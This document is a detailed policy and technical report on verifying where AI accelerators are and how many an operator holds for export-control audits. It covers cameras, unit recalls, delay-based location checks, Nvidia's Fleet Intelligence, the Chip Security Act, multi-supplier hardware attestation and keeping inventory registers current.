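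Arms inspectors have long used cameras for this kind of check. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) watches nuclear material with cameras housed in tamper-indicating containers, and UN inspectors in Iraq installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands. However, IAEA-grade cameras are not on general sale. Avellar and Grunewald found a commercial model with suitable certificates but could not confirm that it records time and place.

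Software can now generate convincing video of a compliant data centre in real time, so an auditor can ask staff to do something unscripted in front of the camera to check that the feed is real. Another safeguard from nuclear verification is a "laser curtain", in which laser scanners draw a virtual boundary around the guarded items and register any movement across it. An operator would then have to falsify two different kinds of sensor at once, and a movement that shows up on the scanner but not on the video is a clear sign that something is wrong.

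Fixed cameras are better at showing that no hardware has left than at establishing what was there to begin with, because a replica that passes close inspection will also look real on camera. Cameras are most useful after a proper site visit, because the auditor can then rely on the count from that visit for longer.

In an auditor-directed walkthrough, the operator's staff carry the camera and the auditor tells them where to go. They start outside the building, continue to the server rooms, and show rack labels, serial numbers and the management software's list of accelerators. The auditor may have them open a particular server or hold up a code just read out to them. The video should be continuous from the street to the rack, since after a cut the auditor couldn't be sure which building the rack is in.

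A live video walkthrough suits data centres where permanent cameras aren't practical, and an auditor can order one quickly when the results of another check are unclear. It takes up staff time but needs no installation. The auditor should be suspicious if the connection drops at a moment that suits the operator, if staff can't reach the requested rack, or if the layout doesn't match the map. Like a visit, a walkthrough covers only a single day, and the auditor sees even less than a visitor would because someone else is holding the camera.

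The IAEA's history shows the risk of relying on inspections of declared sites. Its early safeguards consisted largely of visits to known facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear-weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. It later began to assess all the information available about a country's nuclear capabilities.

### Asking for units back

Owners can also send the hardware to an inspector. In the scheme Avellar and Grunewald describe, the Bureau of Industry and Security or an accredited auditor draws serial numbers at random from a central register. The owner then has 24 to 48 hours to ship the matching units to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there compare each unit with the register, look for swapped labels and replicas, and return it. Late arrival, signs of tampering or failure to send a unit would lead to an investigation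 or a visit.

The 48-hour deadline is short so that the owner can't easily fetch a unit from another country before shipping it. That is still enough time for a flight from almost anywhere, but the owner would also have to use an established carrier such as DHL or FedEx. The carrier's record of where it collected the parcel is probably better evidence than the arrival time.

If owners send their accelerators to an office for inspection, inspectors don't have to travel and owners don't have to host them. But the offices would need secure storage and staff who know what an accelerator should look like, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. The bureau could also lend owners spare accelerators while theirs are away.

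They expect the burden on data centres to be small because operators already replace failed units, about nine a year for every 2,000 in one study. But the burden depends on the size of the programme. At that rate, operator A would replace about 90 units a year, and the 300 returns needed to detect a 1% shortfall would be in addition to those. A could easily handle ten requests a year, but that would give only about a 10% chance of detecting a 1% shortfall.

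A few requests are much better at detecting large-scale diversion. If an owner has sold half its accelerators, five requests have about a 97% chance of exposing it. A company that kept only replicas, as prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case, would probably fail at the first request, because embassy staff could examine the unit at length and try to switch it on.

### Timing a signed reply

Satellite navigation can't verify a chip's location inside a data centre, because the signals are too weak to get through the walls and are easy to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compared several alternatives and found the most promising to be delay-based schemes, which rely on the fact that no signal travels faster than light.

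To check where an accelerator is, a "landmark" server at a known location sends it a random number. The accelerator signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. The server then verifies the signature against the public key in the register and notes how long the exchange took. Because the number is new each time, nobody can record a reply in advance and play it back.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so

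distance ≤ 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2.

A round trip of 10 milliseconds means that the accelerator is at most 1,000 km away. It is normally much closer, because cables take detours and routers, as well as the signing itself, use up time. (Radio links and some newer fibres carry signals at close to 300 km per millisecond, so a very cautious verifier would allow 1,500 km.)

The result gives only a maximum distance from the landmark, without a direction or address, but that is often enough. The Chinese island of Hainan is roughly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a signed reply to a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds rules out Hainan and everything north of it. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would need a reply in little more than a millisecond to rule out China. This is why it helps to put many landmarks close to the borders that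 matter.

A fast reply shows that the key is nearby, but a slow one shows very little about where it is. An operator can always add delay to make the accelerator seem farther away, but this widens the area in which it could be and makes compliance harder to prove. If replies that used to take 4 milliseconds suddenly take 40, the verifier also has a reason to ask why.

Making an accelerator seem closer than it is would be more useful to a smuggler. A smuggler could do this with faster lines if the verifier estimates distance from ordinary internet speeds, but not if the verifier uses the maximum physically possible signal speed. An attacker who controlled a landmark could falsify the measured time, so relying on just one landmark would be unwise. Finally, somebody might extract the key and install it in a device at the approved address. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee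 and Happel, proposes identifying an accelerator by small physical differences in its hardware rather than by a key. It reports up to 100% accuracy in recognising the same unit again, though only in small-scale tests.

Published cost estimates are low. Avellar and Grunewald put the firmware at under $1 million and the landmark network at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The network range comes from an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, reported in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, the most expensive network would cost as much per year as about 400 accelerators. It may be possible to spend less, since a demonstration on H100s used servers from Google's ordinary cloud service.

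The method also avoids the sampling problem, because software can send a request to all 20,000 of operator A's accelerators as easily as to 300. But it only works once an accelerator has power and a network connection, so the 192 units in operator A's storeroom cannot reply, and neither can a unit in a shipping crate. This is a serious gap. Transformer reports that investigations have found that smuggling typically happens in transit, often through a shell company in a third country that imports the hardware legally and then disappears. A verifier could partly close the gap by setting a deadline for each exported accelerator's first report and investigating those that miss it. This would reveal a diversion some weeks after it happened.

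In September 2026, Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published a study of the options. They judged delay-based checks and physical inspections to be the two best methods and compared their costs and benefits. In their summary, they call delay-based checks more cost-effective and conclude that the best system would probably combine them with a small number of inspections. Avellar and Grunewald arrive at a similar arrangement, with signals as the continuous first line and visits for high-risk exports and unexplained anomalies. That makes sense, since an inspector can examine the crates and storerooms that the signals miss.

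### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia now offers something close to this for free. TRT World described the location feature in December 2025, before its release. The customer installs a software agent that reads data from the GPUs to monitor their health, integrity and inventory. It uses the chips' confidential-computing functions, which protect data during processing and can also be used to verify the device. The delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers gives an approximate location. Nvidia planned to start with its Blackwell generation and was exploring support for the older Hopper and Ampere chips.

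The product, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026 as a free service that Nvidia manages, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). At first customers could choose whether to use it, which limited its value against smuggling because smugglers were unlikely to opt in.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require some neoclouds outside the United States to install a tracking tool. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool will verify which chips these companies have, and where, for audits by the US Commerce Department. It already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Nvidia also said it would check customers' sites after delivery to make sure the hardware was still there. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological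 leadership are core priorities* notes that the company has not disclosed how it will enforce the rule or what penalties it will impose.

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The 100,000 GPUs under Fleet Intelligence mostly belong to customers who chose to install it, so they probably include few smuggled chips. The new requirement should reach more doubtful customers, but only those Nvidia knows about, and it may not know about a neocloud that buys through two resellers.

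Fleet Intelligence covers only Nvidia's products, just as a supplier's register covers only its own. If a data centre also houses TPUs or AMD's accelerators, it would need an equivalent from each designer, or an inspector would have to check those chips by hand. An auditor would also depend on Nvidia for the servers that measure the delay and the software that reports it, which is awkward because Nvidia earns its money by selling to the firms under audit.

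### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require location verification for advanced AI chips exported from the US. Chip makers would also have to report credible information about diversion, and the department would study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

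The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026, and the Senate later included it in its version of the annual defence bill. The Korea Times reports in *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) that the Trump administration commented on this and two related measures in November without endorsing them. Eastland, citing unnamed sources in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the bill needed, had agreed by early December to include it in the final defence package. The bill is not yet law because Congress still has to pass the package, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

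Chip companies have objected that the requirements are premature. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, another trade group, called the tracking rules "burdensome" in a letter to the House committee and asked for a review of their technical feasibility first. The semiconductor association, whose members include Nvidia, wrote again in March 2026. Infobae reports that it described the requirements as new, untested and possibly unworkable. The deadline is also disputed. Transformer notes that companies would have 180 days to comply, while major changes to a chip's architecture usually take two to three years.

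Supporters reply that the chips would not need a redesign. James Petrie, a security expert at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows the necessary key is already in its processors. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that Nvidia would only have to issue a firmware update, and by one IAPS estimate the work could take as little as six months. Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply. The representatives never put this in writing, according to Infobae, and Nvidia has neither confirmed nor denied it.

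Since the first letter, Fleet Intelligence has made it hard to argue that the technology is unworkable, at least for Nvidia. The claim that it is untested still has some force, because the more than 100,000 GPUs that report to Nvidia belong mostly to customers with no reason to deceive the company. There is no comparable public record of how the technology performs against an operator who is trying to do so. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects more broadly that tracking doesn't fit the way companies build, deploy and move chips. The gap during transit partly supports this objection, although registers and inspections can cover some of that gap.

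The bill also leaves companies a choice of method. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, says periodic on-site audits would be acceptable for data centres with no outside network connection. Infobae reports that companies could also submit sworn statements. These are much weaker, because a company willing to stage replicas would presumably sign a false statement too. The law's effect will depend on which methods the Commerce Department accepts for which customers.

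Nvidia played down the problem in October, saying that the authorities and the press had found an insignificant amount of diversion compared with the computing capacity China already has. It may be more concerned that foreign customers could see a chip that reports its location as a security risk and turn to suppliers such as Huawei.

China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location-verification features could serve as back doors into secure systems. Nvidia denies this and says its chips contain no kill switches. Delay-based location doesn't need a kill switch, and it doesn't expose the data an accelerator is processing. Nothing in the bill requires "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", according to the text quoted in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*. Supporters add that companies would hold the location data and the government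 would have no direct access to it.

A Chinese regulator might not find that very reassuring, because the company is American and collects the data for a US agency's audits. Under a treaty, each side would probably want its own landmark servers and a chance to examine the firmware. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill next year, which may make agreement harder. It would be much closer to a kill switch than anything in the present bill, because advanced processors would need a licence to operate and would have to verify it before connecting.

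## Attesting a machine built from several suppliers' parts

An accelerator's signed reply can show a verifier how far away the accelerator is. In an attestation, the reply also covers the accelerator's firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls it. If someone has altered the firmware, the reply won't match what the supplier says a correct device should report.

Attestation is fairly simple for a single device but harder for a server, because the server's parts come from several firms, each with its own keys, firmware and records.

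### One accelerator

Suppose the verifier wants to check one of operator A's type X accelerators.

1. The verifier sends a new random number, called a nonce, as in the location check.
2. The accelerator signs the nonce together with its measurements. A measurement is usually a hash, a short fingerprint of a piece of firmware that changes completely if a single bit of the firmware changes.
3. The verifier follows the certificate chain. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a certain device. A factory key signs the accelerator's certificate, and the supplier's root key vouches for the factory key. The verifier already has the public half of the root key.
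4. The verifier compares the measurements with the reference values, which are the hashes that the supplier publishes for correct firmware.
5. The verifier looks up the device's identity in the register.

A device with a home-made key has no certificate that leads back to the supplier, and altered firmware produces a hash that isn't on the supplier's list.

Attestation can't rely on firmware to measure itself, because malicious firmware could report the hash of the genuine version. The root of trust, the part of the device that holds the secret key, therefore takes the measurements. Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* (2024) recommends that the root of trust measure the first modifiable code on a processor, and that each later piece of code be measured before it runs.

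Many devices do this with DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine, a design from the Trusted Computing Group in which the keys themselves depend on the firmware. Each chip leaves the factory with its own secret, S<sub>0</sub>. As the chip starts, it computes

S<sub>1</sub> = f(S<sub>0</sub>, H<sub>1</sub>) and S<sub>2</sub> = f(S<sub>1</sub>, H<sub>2</sub>),

where H<sub>1</sub> and H<sub>2</sub> are the hashes of the first and second stages of firmware, and f is a function that nobody can feasibly run backwards. Each stage derives its signing key from its own secret, so a chip with different firmware ends up with a different key. Each stage also signs a certificate for the next one and puts the next one's measurement in it. Malicious second-stage firmware can't hide, because the first stage has already recorded its hash. But if the first stage is malicious, nothing it certifies is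 reliable, which is why the Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2026) makes trust in each layer depend on all the layers before it.

DICE also helps a device recover from a security flaw. If flawed firmware leaked its key, the corrected version has a different hash and therefore a new key, which the flawed version never had. The certificates can also include warnings, for example that debugging is switched on, which may let somebody tamper with the device while it runs.

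The devices inside a machine need a common protocol for exchanging all this, and most newer devices use SPDM, the Security Protocol and Data Model. One component, the requester, and another, the responder, first agree on a version and a set of algorithms. The requester then fetches the responder's certificates, sends a nonce and asks for measurements. The responder adds its own nonce and signs the exchange. According to *An EAT Profile for Trustworthy Device Assignment* (Poirier, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026), a third party can get everything it needs to rebuild the signed exchange and check the signature for itself. A device can report up to 239 measurements and hold up to eight certificate chains in numbered slots. The supplier normally fills slot 0, the default.

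### A server with eleven roots of trust

In the invented case, operator A has eight accelerators in each server. Suppose each server also has a main processor, a network card and a management controller, and that a different firm makes each of these four kinds of part. The management controller is a small separate computer that technicians use to start, monitor and repair the server remotely. Each server then has eleven parts with their own firmware.

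Each part has to measure itself and sign the result, because the main processor can't reliably measure them all and sign once. On old expansion buses it could, because it was able to read every card's memory directly. *Taxonomy of Composite Attesters* (Richardson, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) explains that on a modern bus such as PCIe, a card's own firmware sits between the processor and the card's memory, and can return whatever values the processor is checking for.

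In 2023, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, published a general architecture for attestation, RFC 9334. The architecture has five main roles. An attester produces evidence about itself. An endorser vouches for the attester, typically by certifying its key. A reference value provider publishes the values that a correct device should report. A verifier evaluates the evidence, and a relying party acts on the result.

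In the IETF's terms, a "verifier" only evaluates evidence, which is a narrower role than the word suggests in an audit. A regulator auditing operator A would be the relying party. It could run the verifier itself or pay somebody else to, but it should at least write the rules for the evaluation, which the IETF calls the appraisal policy. If A wrote them, A could decide that five-year-old firmware with known flaws was acceptable. Suppliers often have two roles. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* states that the company is both endorser and reference value provider for its networking products, so the same firm certifies the device and defines what correct firmware is.

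A server like operator A's is a composite device, which RFC 9334 defines as one whose trustworthiness depends on evaluating all its sub-entities. The RFC's example is a large telecoms router with many slots. Each slot produces evidence about itself, but only the main slot can communicate outside the router. The main slot, called the lead attester, collects the other slots' evidence, adds its own and sends everything to the verifier.

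RFC 9334 does not specify whether each part signs its own evidence and whether the lead attester evaluates it. Richardson and colleagues sort the possibilities into classes. If the lead attester forwards every part's signed evidence without evaluating it, an outside verifier can check each signature itself. If the lead attester evaluates the parts and sends only the verdicts, the verifier has to trust those verdicts and the reference values the operator loaded into the lead attester. In other arrangements, a separate service, possibly run by the part's supplier, evaluates each part.

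Google has the management controller pass each request to the right root of trust and return the signed evidence unopened. The controller has no special authority. If compromised, it could withhold evidence but not forge it, because it doesn't have the signing keys.

Nvidia documents a similar arrangement for the GB200 NVL, which fills a whole rack. Its compute trays contain the processors, GPUs and network devices, and its switch trays connect them. A single switch tray has six parts that sign attestation evidence.

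| Part that signs | What it measures | Where a verifier gets the result |
|---|---|---|
| Root of trust for the management controller | The controller's firmware | Management controller or switch software |
| Root of trust for the FPGA, a reconfigurable chip | The chip's configuration | Management controller or switch software |
| Root of trust for the tray's processor | The processor's startup firmware | Management controller or switch software |
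| Roots of trust for the two NVSwitch chips | Each chip's firmware | Management controller or switch software |
| Trusted Platform Module, a standard security chip | Operating-system bootloaders and some startup settings | Switch software only |

The first five signatures use SPDM. The sixth comes from a different kind of chip by a different route, so a verifier that contacts only the management controller would miss it.

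Both routes in Nvidia's design require a login, so operator A would have to give an outside verifier an account or relay its requests. A relay is acceptable as long as the verifier supplies the nonce. But the nonce is optional in the switch software, and if the request doesn't contain one, the management controller generates it. A verifier that let this happen couldn't tell a new reply from one the operator had stored earlier.

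Scale is less of a problem. Eleven parts in each of 2,500 servers give 27,500 signed statements per round, which ordinary software can easily check.

### Whether the parts are in the same machine

A valid signature identifies the accelerator that produced it, but not the server the accelerator is plugged into. An accelerator in another building could sign the same statement.

To protect the evidence in transit, the lead attester can sign the whole collection, or the verifier can send the same nonce to every part. Either way, the verifier can tell that the statements belong to one request and that nobody has replaced one of them with an older one. But neither method shows where the parts are, so they may not be in the same machine.

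The verifier also needs a description of how the machine should be put together. Richardson and colleagues propose that the lead attester report how each component is attached, and they separate the evaluation of single components from the evaluation of their arrangement. They compare a server to a car in which each wheel attests for itself. Four good wheels are expected, and a fifth is fine if it is in the spare holder, but a car with only three wheels is not trustworthy, even if all three are perfect. The proposal is still an early draft, and its security considerations section contains only a placeholder.

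Google has had to solve the problem in practice. When technicians assemble or repair a machine, its systems create a model of the hardware that should be in it, and from this they generate a signed "policy" for that one machine. For each root of trust, the policy gives

- the root certificate that its signatures should lead back to,
- its unique hardware identity,
- the firmware version it should run,
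- the measurements it should report at each stage of startup, and
- its name and physical position in the machine.

Before Google's scheduler assigns work to a machine, it fetches the machine's policy, sends nonces to all the roots of trust and checks their responses against the policy. It accepts only the exact unit that the policy names, so a genuine accelerator of the same model from another rack would fail. Google can revoke a policy's serial number to stop anyone from reinstating an old policy after a repair.

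This works well for Google, which wants to protect its own users' data and has no reason to deceive itself. An outside verifier can rely on it less, because the operator writes the policy and keeps the hardware. The verifier can reduce this problem by comparing the policy with the server builder's as-built record. A repair ticket should explain any difference between the two.

Confidential computing provides some further evidence. It uses hardware to shield a virtual machine (a software-defined computer that shares a physical one with others) from the operator's own software. The virtual machine can set up a secure SPDM session with a GPU and check the GPU's attestation before accepting it. Poirier and colleagues note that SPDM relies on the host computer only to deliver the messages. The customer therefore knows which GPU its virtual machine is communicating with, but the cryptography doesn't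 show where that GPU is. To check its physical position, the verifier still has to open the server or time the replies.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the audit. To count accelerators, the verifier doesn't need to know which server each one is in. Each accelerator only needs its own key, because if operators A and C both present the same accelerator, its identity will appear twice. But the developer is paying for groups of eight accelerators with fast links between them, so valid signatures from eight accelerators in different buildings would be of little use to it.

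### Who issues the certificates

So far the supplier has certified every key. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes shared specifications for data-centre hardware, is drafting a standard that would let others certify keys too. An operator could issue its own certificate when a device arrives, and a tenant leasing the device could also issue one.

With supplier-issued certificates, the outside verifier has to trust the supplier to guard its root key and the factories to certify only devices they made. The chain for the security chip in Nvidia's switch tray includes a separate certificate authority for the provisioning facility, so a security failure at one plant could make certificates unreliable. The verifier also has to trust each supplier separately, which for operator A's servers means trusting four firms with four root keys.

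Operators have good reasons to want their own certificates. Checking is simpler with one root key for the whole fleet. An operator is also protected if someone later steals a supplier's root key, because the operator relied on that key only once, when it issued its own certificate. On devices that support it, the operator can also burn random bits into the chip on arrival, and the chip then derives its key partly from those bits. Anyone who had extracted the factory secret earlier in the supply chain could not compute the new key.

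None of these benefits extends to an outside verifier, because the operator is the firm under audit. Operator A could issue a valid certificate for a key on an ordinary laptop. A verifier that accepted A's certificates would be trusting A about the hardware it is supposed to check, so it should require the supplier's certificate chain in slot 0.

An auditor might also issue its own certificates. The Open Compute Project's draft allows several certificate owners on one device, each with its own root key, and in principle they need not be operators or tenants. During a site visit, an inspector could examine an accelerator, check the supplier's certificate chain and then certify the device's key for the audit. A later theft of the supplier's root key wouldn't affect the result for that accelerator. A treaty partner might like this option, since otherwise it would have to rely indefinitely on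 a company in the other country. It would still have to trust the supplier's certificate on the day of the visit, and trust that nobody extracted the device's key afterwards.

Some hardware already supports this. Nvidia's BlueField-3, a network card with its own processors, keeps the supplier's certificate chain in slot 0 and accepts customers' chains in additional slots. The procedure for issuing the certificates is less mature. In the current version of SPDM, a device can request a certificate for a key, but it signs the request only with that key, so the issuer can't be sure which device sent it. The draft adds a nonce and a second signature from a key that the issuer already trusts.

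The issuer also has to decide which of the device's keys to certify. If it chooses one that depends on the firmware, the certificate stops working as soon as the firmware changes, which helps an auditor detect the change. But every legitimate update would also invalidate the certificates, and an inspector would have to renew 20,000 of them at operator A alone. The certificate also starts working again if someone restores the old firmware, so successful checks in January and March don't show what the accelerator ran in February.

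The issuer needs a revocation list to withdraw a certificate permanently, but the draft leaves revocation lists to other standards. Several sections of the draft are still marked as to be written, including most of the section on installing certificates.

### Where the reference values come from

A verifier with a signed hash needs a reference value to check it against. *Concise Selector for Endorsements and Reference Values* (Howard, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) lists the firms that may hold some of these values, including silicon makers, device manufacturers, firmware companies, system integrators and service providers. Every new firmware release needs new values. According to an informal IETF wiki page, several services already distribute them, each with its own proprietary scheme.

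Even one supplier's values can be formatted inconsistently. Nvidia publishes its values through a public service. The IETF's *nvidia endorsement distribution api* reports that in April 2025 only one product there, the ConnectX-7 network adapter, used the newer format that the IETF is developing, while the rest used an older one. The ConnectX-7 file also lacked a product identifier where the new format expects one, so a program that collects values from several suppliers would have to construct it. Nvidia's networking files follow the sixth draft of the format, and the company warns that this may change once the standard is final.

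Genuine firmware can fail the comparison too. Nvidia publishes the switch tray's reference values in three sets, one for each update package. The management controller's package always includes an image for the FPGA, so Nvidia requires operators to update the controller and the FPGA together. If they update only one, the pair may match neither the old set nor the new one. During an update, the two switch chips may also briefly run different versions.

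Google reports that most of its attestation failures come from bugs in software rollouts. It keeps the affected machines out of service, reinstalls their software automatically and halts a rollout if failures start to rise. An outside verifier also needs to allow for such failures. If a bad update hit 1% of operator A's servers, 25 servers with 200 accelerators would fail at once, as many accelerators as in the earlier example of a 1% shortfall. The verifier should give A a few days to repair the servers and attest them again, and investigate only those that still fail. Without a deadline, A could blame a bad update indefinitely.

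One way to deal with the scattered sources is an aggregator, a service that collects values from all the suppliers and delivers them as a single package. Howard and colleagues distinguish "shallow trust", where the verifier accepts the package as it is, from "deep trust", where it also gets the suppliers' original files and can check the package against them. Shallow trust may be good enough for an operator that checks its own fleet. In an audit, though, the aggregator might well be the operator or a firm that works for it, and the verifier would then be relying on the audited party to define correct firmware. Deep trust lets the verifier check for itself, and handling the extra files is a small burden compared with that risk.

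Knowing the right values may not be enough to evaluate every part. Deshpande (2026), an engineer at the chip designer Arm, doubts in *Challenges of Remote Attestation for Confidential Computing (CC) Workloads* that any single organisation will build a verifier for all components, because of the knowledge, complexity and cost this would require. He describes two alternatives. In one, a lead verifier sends each part's evidence to a specialised verifier and combines the results. In the other, the verifiers work in sequence, and each adds its result and passes the remaining evidence to the next. A regulator could use either, but it would depend on each supplier's evaluation of its own products. The regulator should keep the raw evidence so that somebody else can repeat the evaluation if there is a dispute.

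### Which formats are finished

This would take less work if all suppliers described their parts in the same way, and they are working towards that. The table shows the status of the main documents.

| Document | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| RFC 9334 | Roles and flow of information in attestation | Finished in 2023 |
| Entity Attestation Token (EAT) | General format for a device's signed claims | Finished, as RFC 9711 |
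| OCP Profile for EAT | Claims that a data-centre device should include | Version 1.0 |
| EAT profile for device assignment | Evidence from GPUs and network cards in confidential computing | Early draft, June 2026 |
| Conceptual Message Wrapper (CMW) | Envelope for the evidence from several parts | Still a draft in June 2026 |
| Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM) | Reference values and endorsements | Draft, June 2026 |
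| Concise Selector for Endorsements and Reference Values (CoSERV) | Queries for reference values | Draft, July 2026 |
| DICE Attestation Architecture 1.3 | Measurements inside DICE certificates | Public review, July 2026 |

A device can already report on itself in a finished format. Most of the unfinished documents deal with combining the evidence and finding the values to compare it with, which a machine with many suppliers needs. The first row may also change, because *Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS) Endorsements* (Thaler, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026), a draft dated October, would update RFC 9334 if the IETF approves it.

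The Open Compute Project's *OCP Profile for IETF Entity Attestation Token* is probably the most useful of the finished documents for an auditor. It aims to set one format for accelerators, hard drives and other devices from any supplier. Each token must contain the nonce, whether debugging is on, an identifier for the format, and the measurements. The device must also supply the certificate for its signing key. A unique device number, the time since the last start and the number of starts are optional. An auditor would want all three; for example, a rise in the number of starts between two checks shows that the device restarted. But according to the specification, a verifier typically cannot confirm the optional items.

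Suppliers can still use their own variants of a common format. The measurements in this profile use structures from CoRIM, which is still unfinished (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest*, 2026). Intel has its own extension of CoRIM, and files that use it need software with specific support for it, according to the IETF's *Intel profile* (2025). An operator that buys from several suppliers could simplify verification by requiring the Open Compute Project's format in its purchase contracts, much as it can ask for serial numbers in platform certificates.

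### What a valid result leaves open

Suppose all 20,000 of operator A's rented accelerators return valid attestations, and so do the processors, network cards and management controllers around them. The verifier then has strong evidence that these devices exist, are powered on, and started with the firmware their suppliers released.

Other parts in the servers may not be able to attest at all. The draft by Poirier and colleagues allows older PCIe devices so that operators can keep using them, but it requires only a vendor code and a product code, which the device doesn't sign. The software that compiles the list can therefore give such a device any name. An auditor should treat these entries like any other line in the operator's inventory and check some of them by hand.

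The measurements don't cover all the software. On the switch tray, the security chip records the startup firmware, drivers and security settings, and the operating system's bootloaders. It doesn't record programs that an administrator starts later. The Trusted Computing Group's format has a flag for software that isn't measured again after it loads. A match with the reference value means that the firmware is the version the supplier intended to release, but that version may contain flaws the supplier hasn't found.

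Nvidia's reference files leave out measurements that differ from unit to unit, such as serial numbers, and Nvidia instructs verifiers to ignore any measurement without a reference value. This way, one file can be used to check the firmware of every tray of the same model. But software that only follows these instructions would pass any genuine tray, including one that belongs to somebody else, so auditors have to compare the tray with the register in a separate step.

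Attestation also can't reveal a machine that the operator never presents. In the invented case, the 128 accelerators that went to an undeclared address might pass every check, but nobody will send them a nonce. The verifier will notice that machines are missing only if it compares the replies with a complete register.

A valid result also doesn't show how much work the accelerators did. Operator A's 20,000 accelerators would produce the same attestations whether they ran at 40% utilisation for 90 days, doing about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or stood idle the whole time. The result describes the machine only as it was at the last check, so the verifier has to repeat the check after every repair that replaces a part.

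Finally, attestation assumes that the secret key stays in the device, but people with physical access to the hardware have undermined some attestation schemes. Engineers from AMD, Nvidia, Google and Broadcom contributed to an Open Compute Project draft in which the operator burns random bits into a chip to defend against someone who has already extracted the factory secret. This protects the operator from thieves in the supply chain. It does much less for an outside verifier, who mainly worries about the operator, because the operator has the hardware to itself for years after burning in the bits.

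The Trusted Computing Group accepts that the chain of trust has to end outside the cryptography, with part of it resting on design reviews, manufacturing audits, and physical security. For a company checking its cloud provider, the supplier's assurances and a locked building may be enough. A treaty partner would also want seals and inspections. Some researchers have gone further and designed checks that don't rely on any processor in the operator's machines.

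## Keeping the register correct when parts are replaced or pooled

Data centres routinely replace broken parts, and each replacement makes the register wrong until somebody updates it. The operator's logs may not reveal the change. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) traced faults on Delta, a supercomputer at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. They identified each GPU by its server and its address on the server's internal bus. A replacement in the same slot normally gets the same address, so logs that identify GPUs this way don't distinguish it from the original.

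Pooled hardware, such as operator C's, poses a different problem because the accelerators can stay in place while their customers, memory or network links change several times a day.

### Replacing an accelerator

Suppose an accelerator fails in one of operator A's servers. If it is a field-replaceable unit, meaning that technicians can swap it on site without returning the machine, they replace it with a spare. The register then needs five changes.

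1. The technician closes the old unit's entry, with the time, the fault and the number of the repair ticket. The entry stays in the register, because an auditor may later need to know where the unit was in a given week.
2. The operator records where the old unit goes, and whoever receives it confirms that it arrived.
3. The new unit proves its identity by signing a nonce, and the verifier looks it up. The register should list it as a spare that A holds. If the register says that it is running at operator B, one of the two records is false.
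4. The whole machine attests again, against a new description that names the new unit. A technician who opened the server could have changed more than one part.
5. If the new unit has a different speed or amount of memory, the operator updates the figures for the server and the cluster.

Until the machine passes step 4, its hours count as out of service. This is a small burden on the operator, because careful operators already test a repaired machine before using it again. Google Cloud's *Proactive prevention* describes putting repaired systems through the same stress tests as new ones, including checks of power, cooling and high-speed networking. An auditor can compare the date of that test with the date in the register.

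Some repairs change more than one entry. Each Nvidia GB200 "superchip" connects two GPUs and a main processor, so a technician who replaces the whole assembly has to close three entries and open three new ones. A repair firm might also move a working processor to a new board. The processor keeps its secret key but the board's serial number changes, so the register should use the key to identify the processor and list the board as a part that can change.

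### How many swaps to expect

Delta has 448 A100s and 608 H100s. Its operators replaced four A100s over 895 days because they would not start, and two H100s over 146 days because of memory faults. That is six replacements in about 1,340 GPU-years, or 0.45% a year, which is the rate *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* uses. At that rate, the 30,000 accelerators in the invented case would need about 135 replacements a year, or 33 in the 90 days.

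Delta's rate is based on only six replacements. If failures are independent, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.16% to 0.97%, or 12 to 72 swaps in the invented case. The rate may also differ between the two models. The H100s' rate (0.82%) was more than twice the A100s' (0.36%), but two replacements are very weak evidence of a difference.

Older hardware could fail far more often. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites an analysis of the 18,688 GPUs in the Titan supercomputer, which ran from 2012 to 2019. They lasted 2.8 years on average before failing, and *GATE* puts the failure rate at about 0.3 per GPU per year. At that rate, the invented case would have about 2,200 failures in 90 days. The replacement GPUs that Titan's operators installed in 2017 lasted longer, so a single rate may not hold even for one machine over its whole life. A verifier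 should use the rate for accelerators of the same model and age, and the supplier's warranty returns are probably the best source.

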